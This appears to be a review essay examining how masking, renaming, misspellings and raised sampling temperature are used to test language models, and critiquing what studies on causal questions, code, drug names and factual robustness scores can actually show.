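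The random baseline can also be used with models that only predict the next token, since anyone can hide random words in a prompt. It works like the length-matched controls of the previous section, although deleting a verb may leave a stranger sentence than deleting an adjective. Masked fine-tuning is harder to apply to these models. Madsen and colleagues suggest masking random input tokens in training while the model still learns to predict the next token, but they leave this to future work. It also would not help an outsider testing a commercial model that they cannot retrain.

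They mention that it would be simpler to tell the model that the text may contain redactions marked "REDACTED". A chatbot probably understands that instruction, but it may then try to guess the missing word rather than read the text without it.

### Models that learn from masks

Diffusion language models should be better subjects for masking tests, because they learn and write by filling in masks. The software puts a row of mask tokens where the answer will go, and the model fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes such a model and argues that it learns to treat a mask as "no information at this position".

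Even so, extra masks can make diffusion models less accurate. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) gave these models simple puzzles, such as choosing the adjective from three words. The models had to infer the rule from 10 useful examples mixed with 40 irrelevant ones. The answer needed only one mask token, but the researchers added more after it. The extra masks lowered the accuracy of LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by up to 23 points in its base version and 27 in its chat version. Extra dots in the same place lowered accuracy by only 3 and 10 points, respectively.

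The result shows that a model can learn what a mask means and still be distracted by it. Further training removed much of the problem by rewarding LLaDA for giving the same answer regardless of the number of masks. The masks were empty slots for output and didn't hide any part of the question, so the result doesn't show how LLaDA handles a missing input word.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested whether learning from masks also helps a model cope with missing words. It compared two diffusion models, which learn from masks, with next-token models of similar size. It damaged prompts in 32 ways, including typos and shuffled words as well as deleted words. On school mathematics problems, LLaDA lost 31% of its original accuracy on average, compared with 47% for Llama 3. But Dream, the other diffusion model, lost 37%, compared with about 32% for Qwen2.5.

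Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a model's weights and not on the diffusion method. This conclusion rests on only two pairs, and Dream is an awkward test case because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5. The averages also mix deletions with other damage, so they can't show whether mask training helps with missing words in particular.

The same study suggests that the models' internal vectors carry information about the damage. A simple classifier could use them to tell clean from damaged input with over 93% accuracy for all four models. The researchers then masked suspicious words and had the diffusion models fill them in before answering, but none of the five versions of this repair consistently improved results. One version used a spell-checker, which mistook valid names and mathematical variables for errors.

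### Removing one token from GPT-5.2

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studies CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The paper's most detailed test uses "marginal" queries, which ask about the overall probability of something. In an invented example, 40% of people are hard-working, and 70% of hard-working people and 30% of everyone else earn a high salary. Is a high salary more likely than not? The answer is no, because the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%.

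Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, each question 100 times in full. They then removed one token at a time and asked each shortened version another 100 times. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 full runs, but it was almost always wrong when the token "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a second question, nearly identical except for the variable names, the model was right only 8% of the time with the full text. Removing any one of many tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

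Lost information can't explain this, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the token "hard", and a model short of information would be unlikely to improve by losing more. The strangeness of the edited text is at best a partial explanation, since deletions helped as well as harmed. Most likely, small details of the wording tipped the model toward "yes" or "no". With 100 runs each, swings this large can't be chance. But the repeated runs don't show how many other questions behave this way, and Clarke and colleagues published results for only a small set of marginal queries, including a random sample of 25.

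That choice of query also limits the conclusion. Marginal queries belong to the lowest level of CLadder's causal hierarchy and need only a weighted average, so the test measures how easily the model's arithmetic is disrupted. The token test was also probably run without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues label it "gpt-5.2", as they do the results without reasoning, and an initial accuracy of 8% on one question fits that setting much better. GPT-5.2 answered 74.9% of marginal queries correctly without reasoning and 99.1% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, got 90.2% without reasoning and 98.8% with it. A reasoning model may therefore not be as sensitive to a missing "hard".

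In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues hid far more text, removing the background conditions, the description of what causes what, or both. The effect was much smaller, with overall accuracy across five leading models falling by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They argue that the models can't be doing formal causal reasoning if they don't need this information. That argument is strong for questions about interventions but weaker for marginal queries, which made up 1,200 of the 9,866 questions, because those can be answered from the probabilities alone.

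They also removed probabilities from the questions and expected accuracy to fall to 50%, the level of guessing. It stayed 11 to 21 points higher. Some questions may still be solvable with only one number missing. For example, if 90% of hard-working people and 80% of everyone else earn a high salary, then more than half of all people must earn one, however many are hard-working. But accuracy was still well above 50% when all the probabilities were removed, so the models must have used something else, such as everyday knowledge or patterns in how CLadder writes its questions. Clarke and colleagues favour the explanation based on patterns, partly because a simple statistical program using only surface features of the text reached 87%.

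### Right answers to questions that are mostly gone

The coding experiment by Ismailov and Asanova is a more extreme case, since the models usually solved the exercises with most of the instructions deleted. The three models in this experiment, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote one program per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers had already removed the worked examples and the limits on the input, so the models couldn't work out the task from those.

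When the function name was visible, each model passed at least 80% of the time after each of the ten deletions, about as often as with the full instructions. When "solved" replaced the name, each of the first seven deletions lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and accuracy collapsed only after about 80% of the words were gone. Even then, the models had some help from the intact starter code, which in LeetCode exercises usually shows the names and types of the function's inputs.

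Hiding the name seemed to make the models follow the remaining text more closely. After word swaps such as "max" to "min", the median share of programs that still solved the *original* task fell from 46% with the name visible to 34% with it hidden, though ordinary mistakes may again explain part of that fall.

In a third series, Ismailov and Asanova replaced a common word with technical jargon, and 56% of programs still solved the original task when the name was visible. One exercise asked the models to count the segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When "characters" became "phonemes", all six models in this series still split the text at the spaces. The researchers treat this as a failure to adapt, though it is arguably the most sensible reading of a strange instruction. Versions of the models with extended reasoning were no better at adapting,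 and in the jargon series they kept to the original solution 4 points more often.

Models may answer correctly after heavy deletion because they saw the exercises in training and recognised them from the remaining words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by cutting mathematics problems short. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which are not enough to work out the rest of the question. The model completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, exactly as it appears in MATH-500, a public set of problems. It then gave the correct answer, 7.

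The researchers then gave a mathematics version of the same model the first 60% of every problem and recorded how often it reproduced the rest word for word and how often it reached the right answer:

| Model | Problem set | Rest reproduced exactly | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 2.0% |
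| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench was new, so Qwen could not have learned its problems in training. Its problems may also be harder, but that wouldn't stop a model from reciting memorised text. A test that only deleted 40% of each MATH-500 problem would have made Qwen look robust to missing information, even though most of its successes probably came from recalling the missing words.

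Recall is less likely to explain most of newer models' success on medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) hid either the answer choices or the question on 2,576 medical questions. Without the choices, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall is the loss of lucky guesses, since a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four choices would score about 63%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from recognising an answer or ruling out the others, though some questions are also vague without their choices.

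When the models saw only the answer choices, they produced a matching question between 9.3% and 26.8% of the time, with Qwen 3.7 Plus scoring highest. A match is weaker evidence of memory here than in the mathematics test, because the wording didn't have to be identical and a distinctive list of drugs or diseases may be enough to suggest the question. The models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, but some questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

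For every model, the largest group of questions (56% to 71%) was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity doesn't account for most of the score. That is probably right, but they go too far in arguing that memory can explain *only* the correct answers to questions a model can reconstruct. A full question is a much stronger reminder than four possible answers, so a model may recognise a case it has seen before even if it can't reconstruct it from the answers alone.

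## Do models respond to the wording or to the meaning?

Hiding a word removes both its form and its meaning, so the result can't show which one the model was using. To separate them, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed.

One design keeps the structure of a problem and changes its words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) does this with puzzles about stacking blocks. The file that defines the rules uses "stack" for an action and "on" for the relation between two blocks. The altered puzzle replaces these names with "act3" and "pred7" but keeps the rules the same. A model that works from the rules should still find a plan.

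The other design keeps the words and changes the structure. "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" contain the same words but describe different scenes. A program that only registered which words were present couldn't tell them apart. This design is therefore a sensitivity test, while the design that changes only the words is an invariance test.

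### Causal questions without familiar names

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, changed the words in 1,500 questions from CLadder, the test of cause and effect that Clarke and colleagues examined. A question about smoking and cancer becomes one about X1 and X2, with the same probabilities, so a model can no longer rely on knowing that smoking causes cancer. They tested 14 open models with between 3.8 billion and about a trillion parameters. Only the first word of the answer counted, so the models couldn't work through the arithmetic in writing.

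On questions about interventions, such as whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for the five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for the nine large ones. Guessing gives about 50%, so the small models lost roughly two-thirds of their lead over guessing and the large ones roughly half.

Yu and Zhou offer two checks to show that the symbols didn't just make every question harder. The small models lost almost no accuracy on questions about plain observations, and none on a separate set of CLadder questions about invented words. Neither check is convincing, because the models already scored close to 50% on both sets and had little accuracy to lose. One of the models answered "no" to every intervention question about invented words.

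Some of the altered questions are also faulty. In one of Yu and Zhou's three printed examples, X3 stands for freckles in the probabilities, but the question asks about X2, which stands for "treatment". In another, the probabilities are still about people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge some mildly ungrammatical phrases, but the freckles question is unanswerable as written. They chose the examples in which one model lost the most confidence, so such faults may be rarer in the other questions.

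Splitting the questions by topic gives better evidence. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on smoking but rose by 8.8 on water, as one would expect if the models had been using their knowledge of well-known causes. The pattern isn't consistent, though. Penguins are near the top of the list and taxes near the bottom, and results varied widely between models.

Scores fell most on two tests of everyday causal knowledge, where a program replaced every noun. The large models' scores fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. But the nouns contain information needed to answer the questions. Whether a lit match starts a fire when it falls into a bucket depends on whether the bucket holds petrol or water, and no one could tell which from "X1 falls into X2". As Clarke and colleagues point out, everyday questions of this kind mix causal knowledge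 with causal reasoning.

Replacing names with symbols sometimes lowered accuracy less when models saw solved examples or reasoned before answering. After seeing five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.2% of the symbol questions correctly, more than the 64.0% it got with ordinary names and no examples. But for the other small models, the examples narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on the intervention questions, although about a fifth of its outputs had no usable answer. Yu and Zhou limit their conclusion to models that answer without examples.

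### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

A model that relies on familiar words would perform worse after renaming, but a drop in performance has at least four other possible causes. The replacement may break the sentence, as in the freckles question. The new names may be rarer in the training text or split into more unusual tokens. The prompt may become longer. Or the old names may have carried information that the task needs.

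*ALIAS* (2026) gives an idea of how much new names alone can lower correctness when models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system must behave. On tasks the models had never seen, and so had no memorised answers for, renaming lowered correctness by 4.9 points for a Qwen model and 1.3 for a Gemma model. *ALIAS* concludes that a drop after renaming combines the effects of memorisation, the new names themselves, and grading that depends on names. The tasks are too different from CLadder to subtract one figure from the other, but an effect of this size could account for a good part of a seven-point gap.

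In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of strange tokens and longer prompts by adding typing errors or filler words to questions. Hitting a wrong key turns "reason" into "reaspn", which the model's software will probably split into several unusual pieces. With errors like this in a tenth of the words, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% on school mathematics problems. Swapping neighbouring letters instead lowered its score to 56.9%. Adding "um" and "you know", which lengthens the prompt but leaves the other words whole, barely changed the score (84.0%).

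That makes prompt length an unlikely cause, but a stricter control is less convincing. Zhu and colleagues compared typing errors with neutral padding that added the same number of tokens. On 500 problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. The gap between padding and wrong keys is only ten problems. In the main experiment, wrong keys and swapped letters had lowered the same model's scores by 18 and 28 points on the same benchmark at the same error rate, so the control run barely reproduced the effect it was meant to explain. A larger analysis of 4,160 answers gives firmer support, because correct answers were more likely to become wrong when more of the tokens had broken up, even after allowing for length.

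Zhu and colleagues also found that the broken pieces often drew more than their share of the model's attention, and they suggest that this diverts it from the evidence. But when they made the models attend to the misspelt text as they had to the clean text, accuracy fell further in three of the four models. Restoring only the clean tokens reliably helped one model, while restoring both the tokens and the attention pattern recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three. The diverted attention is therefore not a separate fault that can be corrected on its own. The amount of diversion also did not help to predict which answers were wrong, once the analysis accounted for whether an error in the text affected a number.

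Swapping letters or digits in mathematics problems made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when the swap was in a number, compared with 33% otherwise. But turning 48 into 84 changes the problem, and a model that solved the new problem correctly would still be marked wrong. The 33% is therefore a fairer measure of sensitivity to spelling.

Newer commercial models have the same weakness. On 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Reasoning may have made the drop larger, though the samples were small.

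None of these losses shows that the model took a shortcut, which would mean ignoring the meaning because a familiar word suggests an answer. A model that can't recognise "reaspn" has instead failed to work out the meaning from the wording.

### Misleading names in computer code

Programs are a good place to look for shortcuts, because renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed the functions and variables in 600 pieces of code. They call too much trust in such names "lexical superstition". One version of the code used placeholders such as "func0" and "var0", and another used real names borrowed from an unrelated program. The model then had to choose between a description of the code itself and a description of the program that had supplied the borrowed names.

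| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Placeholders lowered the scores of three of the four models by almost nothing, so those models could match the code to its description without descriptive names. Borrowed names lowered the same three models' scores by 20 to 25 points. The loss of the old names can't explain this drop, because the placeholders removed them too. The borrowed names must have misled the models, though the three newer ones still chose correctly about three times in four. The models' own summaries also moved towards the description of the unrelated program, but stayed closer to the correct one.

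In another test, the names may have been the best evidence of what the code was for. The models had to finish a function from its first lines, with no description of its purpose. One function was meant to calculate the average distance of numbers from their mean. When names such as "even_odd_count" replaced the originals, GPT-3.5 wrote code that counted odd and even numbers, which Shen and colleagues scored as a failure. But the lines it was given only calculated a mean, so a programmer asked to finish a function called "even_odd_count" might well have done the same.

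To address this difficulty, Shen and colleagues added a control in which the model didn't need the name. They asked for the type of a variable, such as text or a list, when the surrounding code already determined it. Across 317 variables and three models, renaming changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and no change from the original was statistically significant. Some of these questions were easy, but the result suggests that names matter much less when the code determines the answer.

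Warning the models about altered names and showing them examples reduced the losses but didn't remove them. Training CodeT5, a small code model, on code with placeholders raised its score for summaries of code with borrowed names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered its score on ordinary code from 22.6 to 20.9. The scores measure word overlap with a reference summary. Names are usually accurate, so a model that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

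### Knowing a drug or reading its suffix

Drug names carry information by design. The World Health Organization standardises many of their endings, so a doctor who meets an unfamiliar name ending in "-cillin" can infer that it is probably an antibiotic. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how far models rely on such endings and how far on knowledge of the particular drug. For each of 653 drugs, they replaced the beginning of the name, the ending or both with made-up syllables. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

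| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability of the right definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
| Dimicillin | Made up | Real | 0.70 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Made up | 0.20 |
| Dimiglimto | Made up | Made up | 0.10 |

The total signal is the difference between the fully real and fully made-up names, here 0.80. The affix score is the share that the real ending supplies by itself:

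(0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75

The same calculation for the real beginning gives a stem score of 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the holistic score, which appears only when both halves are real and represents knowledge of the particular drug. Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten sets of made-up syllables. They assigned each drug to the category whose score led by at least 0.1, and labelled it "no signal" if the total wasn't reliably above 0.1.

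Their main subject was Olmo 3 7B, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data as well as the model:

| Category | Choosing a definition | Saying whether a drug treats a condition |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 384 drugs | 334 drugs |
| Mainly the ending | 120 | 80 |
| Mainly the whole name | 115 | 172 |
| Mainly the beginning, or mixed | 34 | 67 |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the no-signal drugs as ones for which Olmo showed no real sign of knowledge. That description is fair for the definitions, where Olmo gave the correct option the highest probability of the four only 24% of the time. It is less certain for the treatment questions, because a model that accepts every name as a real drug also gives no signal. Meditron, a medical model, accepted almost any string, so it treated 91% of its 474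 no-signal drugs on those questions as real.

The design controls well for strange tokens. "Dimicillin" and "dimiglimto" begin with the same made-up syllables, so the odd beginning can't explain why a model treats them differently. Mo and colleagues also found no significant link between the affix score and how the software split a name into tokens. When they copied internal vectors from a run with a real ending into a run with a fully made-up name, the model's answer moved towards the class that the ending implied. For drugs in the ending category, this worked about as well as copying the vectors of the real drug's name.

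Ai2 notes that relying on the ending isn't necessarily a problem. Olmo preferred the right definition for 87% of the drugs in the ending category, compared with 88% in the whole-name category. But relying on the ending can cause errors about facts that differ between drugs with the same ending. For example, Olmo attributed the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, to antazoline, an antihistamine. Ai2 adds that Olmo relied more on the ending for drugs that were rarer in its training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.21) and appeared only when the model chose a definition.

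Mo and colleagues also tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on made-up drug names with real endings. The endings consistently made the models more likely to choose the matching drug class, even though they could answer that the drug didn't exist. On the multiple-choice questions, this effect was stronger in larger models. Asking for written reasoning first generally made the models more cautious, but also slightly less likely to recognise real drugs.

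### The same words with a different meaning

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sentences like the two about the cupcake to study models' internal vectors. They added a paraphrase of the original, "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon." At each layer, they averaged each sentence's token vectors into one. The model passed if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the sentence with the different meaning. Random vectors would pass about a third of the time.

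Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Two models trained to represent the meaning of text did almost perfectly when the misleading sentence named a different person or place. They made more errors when only a property or relation changed, such as when a motorcycle was parked outside a building instead of inside it.

These sentences are natural and grammatical, so malformed items and rare tokens are unlikely explanations. But the distance between vectors doesn't measure how a model answers questions. A model could encode who holds what and use it when asked, even if that detail hardly changes the average vector. A person sorting captions by overall similarity might also group the two cupcake sentences together.

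The finding therefore applies most directly to software that relies on such distances, including some automatic graders. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, compares texts by their vectors. In 64% of cases, it scored the real summary no higher than a text that reused the document's words without summarising it. Rizwan and colleagues also looked at model editing, which changes a single fact stored in a model. An edit changed the model's most likely next token for 56.6% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. Similar wording made these unintended changes more common, but most of the effect occurred without it.

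### When is the wording fair evidence?

The five studies differ in how many rival explanations they dealt with:

| Study | Explanations it made unlikely | Main doubts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Zhou, causal questions | None conclusively | Faulty items, the cost of new names and, where every noun changed, lost information |
| Zhu and colleagues, misspellings | Longer prompts | Changed numbers |
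| Shen and colleagues, code | Broken programs and, in the choice of descriptions, the loss of the old names | Names as real evidence of purpose |
| Mo and colleagues, drugs | Strange beginnings and the way names split into tokens | "No signal" may mean that the model accepts any name |
| Rizwan and colleagues, sentence vectors | Broken sentences and rare tokens | Whether the distances affect answers |

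The code and drug studies give the strongest evidence that wording drives some answers, because both include a control name that is just as unfamiliar but suggests nothing. Using the wording isn't necessarily wrong, though, since people do it too. Earlier research that Shen and colleagues cite found that descriptive names help programmers find defects faster and that misleading ones can give them a false first impression.

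*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested small open models on the same 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked on in an earlier experiment. The task was to predict a function's output, which doesn't depend on the names. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.8%, 64.2% and 51.8%. Uninformative names didn't lower the model's accuracy, but misleading names lowered it much more than they did for the students as a group. Beginners, however, fell from 34.2% to 26.3% with misleading names. The samples are small, and the model was still more accurate than the students in every condition.

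Results for larger models are mixed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary planning tasks but none when random strings replaced every name. Random strings are both meaningless and unfamiliar, so this result doesn't show which property caused the failures. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that renaming variables lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. GPT-5.2 fell much further, from 99.2% to about 76%, while another leading model's accuracy dropped less. But GPT-5.2 scored about as low after other rewrites that preserved what the code did, so it may have been reacting to altered code in general and not to the loss of familiar names.

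## Does raising the temperature expose weak knowledge or only add noise?

Masking and renaming change the question, while raising the temperature makes the model's less likely tokens more likely. If a model names the right city at a low temperature and a wrong one at a high temperature, it may know the answer only weakly, and one group of researchers has based a measure of factual knowledge on this idea. But a higher temperature also makes unrelated tokens more likely, and these can spoil an answer that the model knows well.

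### What temperature does to the probabilities

If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum:

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

If token i has the higher logit, this ratio is above 1 at every positive temperature. Temperature therefore never changes the order of the tokens, only how far apart their probabilities are. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

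The earlier example with Cape Town had only three possible tokens. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands or more, and nearly all of them are wrong at any given point. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, a plausible rival has 8, and 50,000 other tokens have −4 each:

| Temperature | Right token | Rival | The 50,000 others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
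| 1.3 | 44.1% | 9.5% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 97.1% |

At a temperature of 2, the right token is still about 1,100 times as likely as any one of the 50,000, but there are so many of them that the model almost always samples one instead. The rival gains very little as the temperature rises. Its probability peaks at about 12% and then falls along with the right token's.

The improbable tokens are called the tail of the distribution. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that sampling from an unreliable tail can produce degenerate text even at a temperature of 1. In a real model, some tail tokens would be harmless, such as a different way to begin the sentence, but many would be fragments of unrelated words.

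Lowering the temperature can't add knowledge either. If the rival were the correct answer in this example, greedy decoding would give the wrong answer every time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) makes the same point about industrial uses, where a low temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model.

### Breaking temperature and the Factual Robustness Score

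Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, use temperature to test how robust a model's knowledge of a fact is. They argue that a model can look certain at temperature zero because the software always picks the most likely token. If a wrong answer replaces the right one as the temperature rises, they don't consider the model's knowledge of that fact robust.

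One study tested GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and two Qwen2.5 models on three sets of factual questions, without giving the models any documents. For each model and question set, the researchers kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and sampled ten answers to each question at each step. An answer could be at most five tokens long and counted as right if it contained the reference answer. A question's breaking temperature is the lowest tested temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right.

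Accuracy fell for every model as the temperature rose, and the Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. Answers about numbers and places tended to be the most robust, and answers that named people or groups the least.

Fastowski and colleagues combine the breaking temperature with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens. They calculate it from the ten most probable tokens at each position as

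H = −Σ p_i × log10(p_i)

and average it over the answer. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all ten are equally likely. Answers with higher entropy tended to break earlier, but the correlation was only −0.48 on average for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers therefore treat entropy and breaking temperature as separate aspects of robustness and merge them into a Factual Robustness Score:

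f = (1 − H)^d × (t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

score = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

Here t is the breaking temperature, and d sets how heavily the score penalises uncertainty. With d at 1, f can be anything from −1 upwards, and the second formula converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. For a fully confident answer, H is 0 and the score simplifies to (t + 2) / (t + 3):

| Breaking temperature of a fully confident answer | Score |
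|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Never broke in the test | 1 |

The formula would reach 1 only if the breaking temperature were infinite, but Fastowski and colleagues assign a score of 1 to every answer that has not broken by the highest temperature they tested.

Average scores ranged from 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.94 for Qwen2.5 14B, with GPT-4o mini at 0.92. Larger models did better within each family, but Qwen2.5 3B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

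### Problems with the score

A confident answer scores between 0.69 and 0.80 if it breaks at any of the ten temperatures. An answer that never breaks scores 1, however uncertain the model was at the start. Since no answer that broke can score above 0.80, Qwen2.5 14B could average 0.94 only if at least two-thirds of its answers never broke. Much of the difference between models probably comes from how many of their answers never broke.

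The low end of the scale is also misleading to a reader who sees the score without the formula. If the model is almost equally divided between two tokens, H is about 0.30, and a one-token answer that breaks at 0.2 still scores 0.61.

Ten answers per temperature is a small sample. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly will get four or fewer right out of ten about one time in six, and the fact will then count as broken. The test records the first temperature at which this happens, so chance tends to make breaking temperatures too low. Each model also had its own set of 1,000 questions. A weaker model's set probably contained easier questions, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

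There is a deeper problem with what the breaking temperature measures. In the example with 50,000 improbable tokens, the right token has a 62% chance at 1.2 and 28% at 1.4, so it breaks at 1.4. Changing the invented logits shows what that number depends on:

| Change to the example | Right token at temperature 1 | Breaking temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 1.4 |
| Rival removed | 96% | 1.4 |
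| Rival's logit raised from 8 to 9 | 71% | 1.4 |
| Logits of the 50,000 others lowered from −4 to −6 | 88% | 1.6 |

In this example, making the model prefer the right answer to its rival much more or much less strongly doesn't change the breaking temperature. Making the irrelevant tokens less likely raises it, though the model's confidence at a temperature of 1 barely changes. An answer whose rival was almost as likely as the right token would break at a lower temperature, so the breaking temperature does partly reflect weak knowledge, but it also depends on the size of the tail of irrelevant tokens.

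Names may break sooner than numbers for a similar reason. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that names are longer, which gives the model more chances to go wrong. If a name needed four tokens, each with the probabilities in the original example, the model would have a 52% chance of producing the whole name at a temperature of 1 and a 15% chance at 1.2. The name would break at 1.2, whereas a one-token number that the model knew equally well would break at 1.4. The later tokens of a real name are usually easier to predict than the first, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

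### Runaway text instead of wrong answers

If high temperatures mainly exposed weak knowledge, models would still finish their answers but get more of them wrong. La Rosa (2026) tested this in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, collecting 232,700 responses from 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro. They reasoned in writing before answering, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro.

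Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, which La Rosa calls temperature fragility. The other seven lost at most 10. The table gives the results for the six fragile models and two of the robust ones:

| Model | Right at 0.7 | Right at 1.0 | Right at 1.3 | Hit the length limit at 0.7 | Hit the length limit at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
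| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

Some responses stopped before the limit but contained no answer that the grading software could read. With these included, the share of failed responses rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models, while the share of finished but wrong answers stayed level or fell.

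One response from Llama 3.1 began with a sensible plan for an accounting problem and ended in strings such as "sediment conduit France called coaching". La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 responses from four models without telling it which model or temperature had produced each one. It labelled all eight of the Llama 3.1 responses that hit the length limit at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text, and all eight from temperature 0.7 as sensible reasoning that had run out of space. The sample is small, but wordier reasoning alone is a poor explanation for the rise from 11% to 86% in responses that hit the limit.

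Nonsense can look like a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the grading software took the last number in the text when it couldn't find a proper final answer. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so the software often counted it as a wrong answer. Fastowski and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because a five-token answer made of random fragments counts against the model just as a false name does.

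A comparison between two models is evidence against reading fragility as missing knowledge. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had almost the same accuracy at temperature 0.7, but when the temperature was raised, Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. Since the two probably learned most of their facts from the same base training, post-training must have changed how much accuracy they lose at high temperatures. La Rosa could not identify which part of post-training was responsible.

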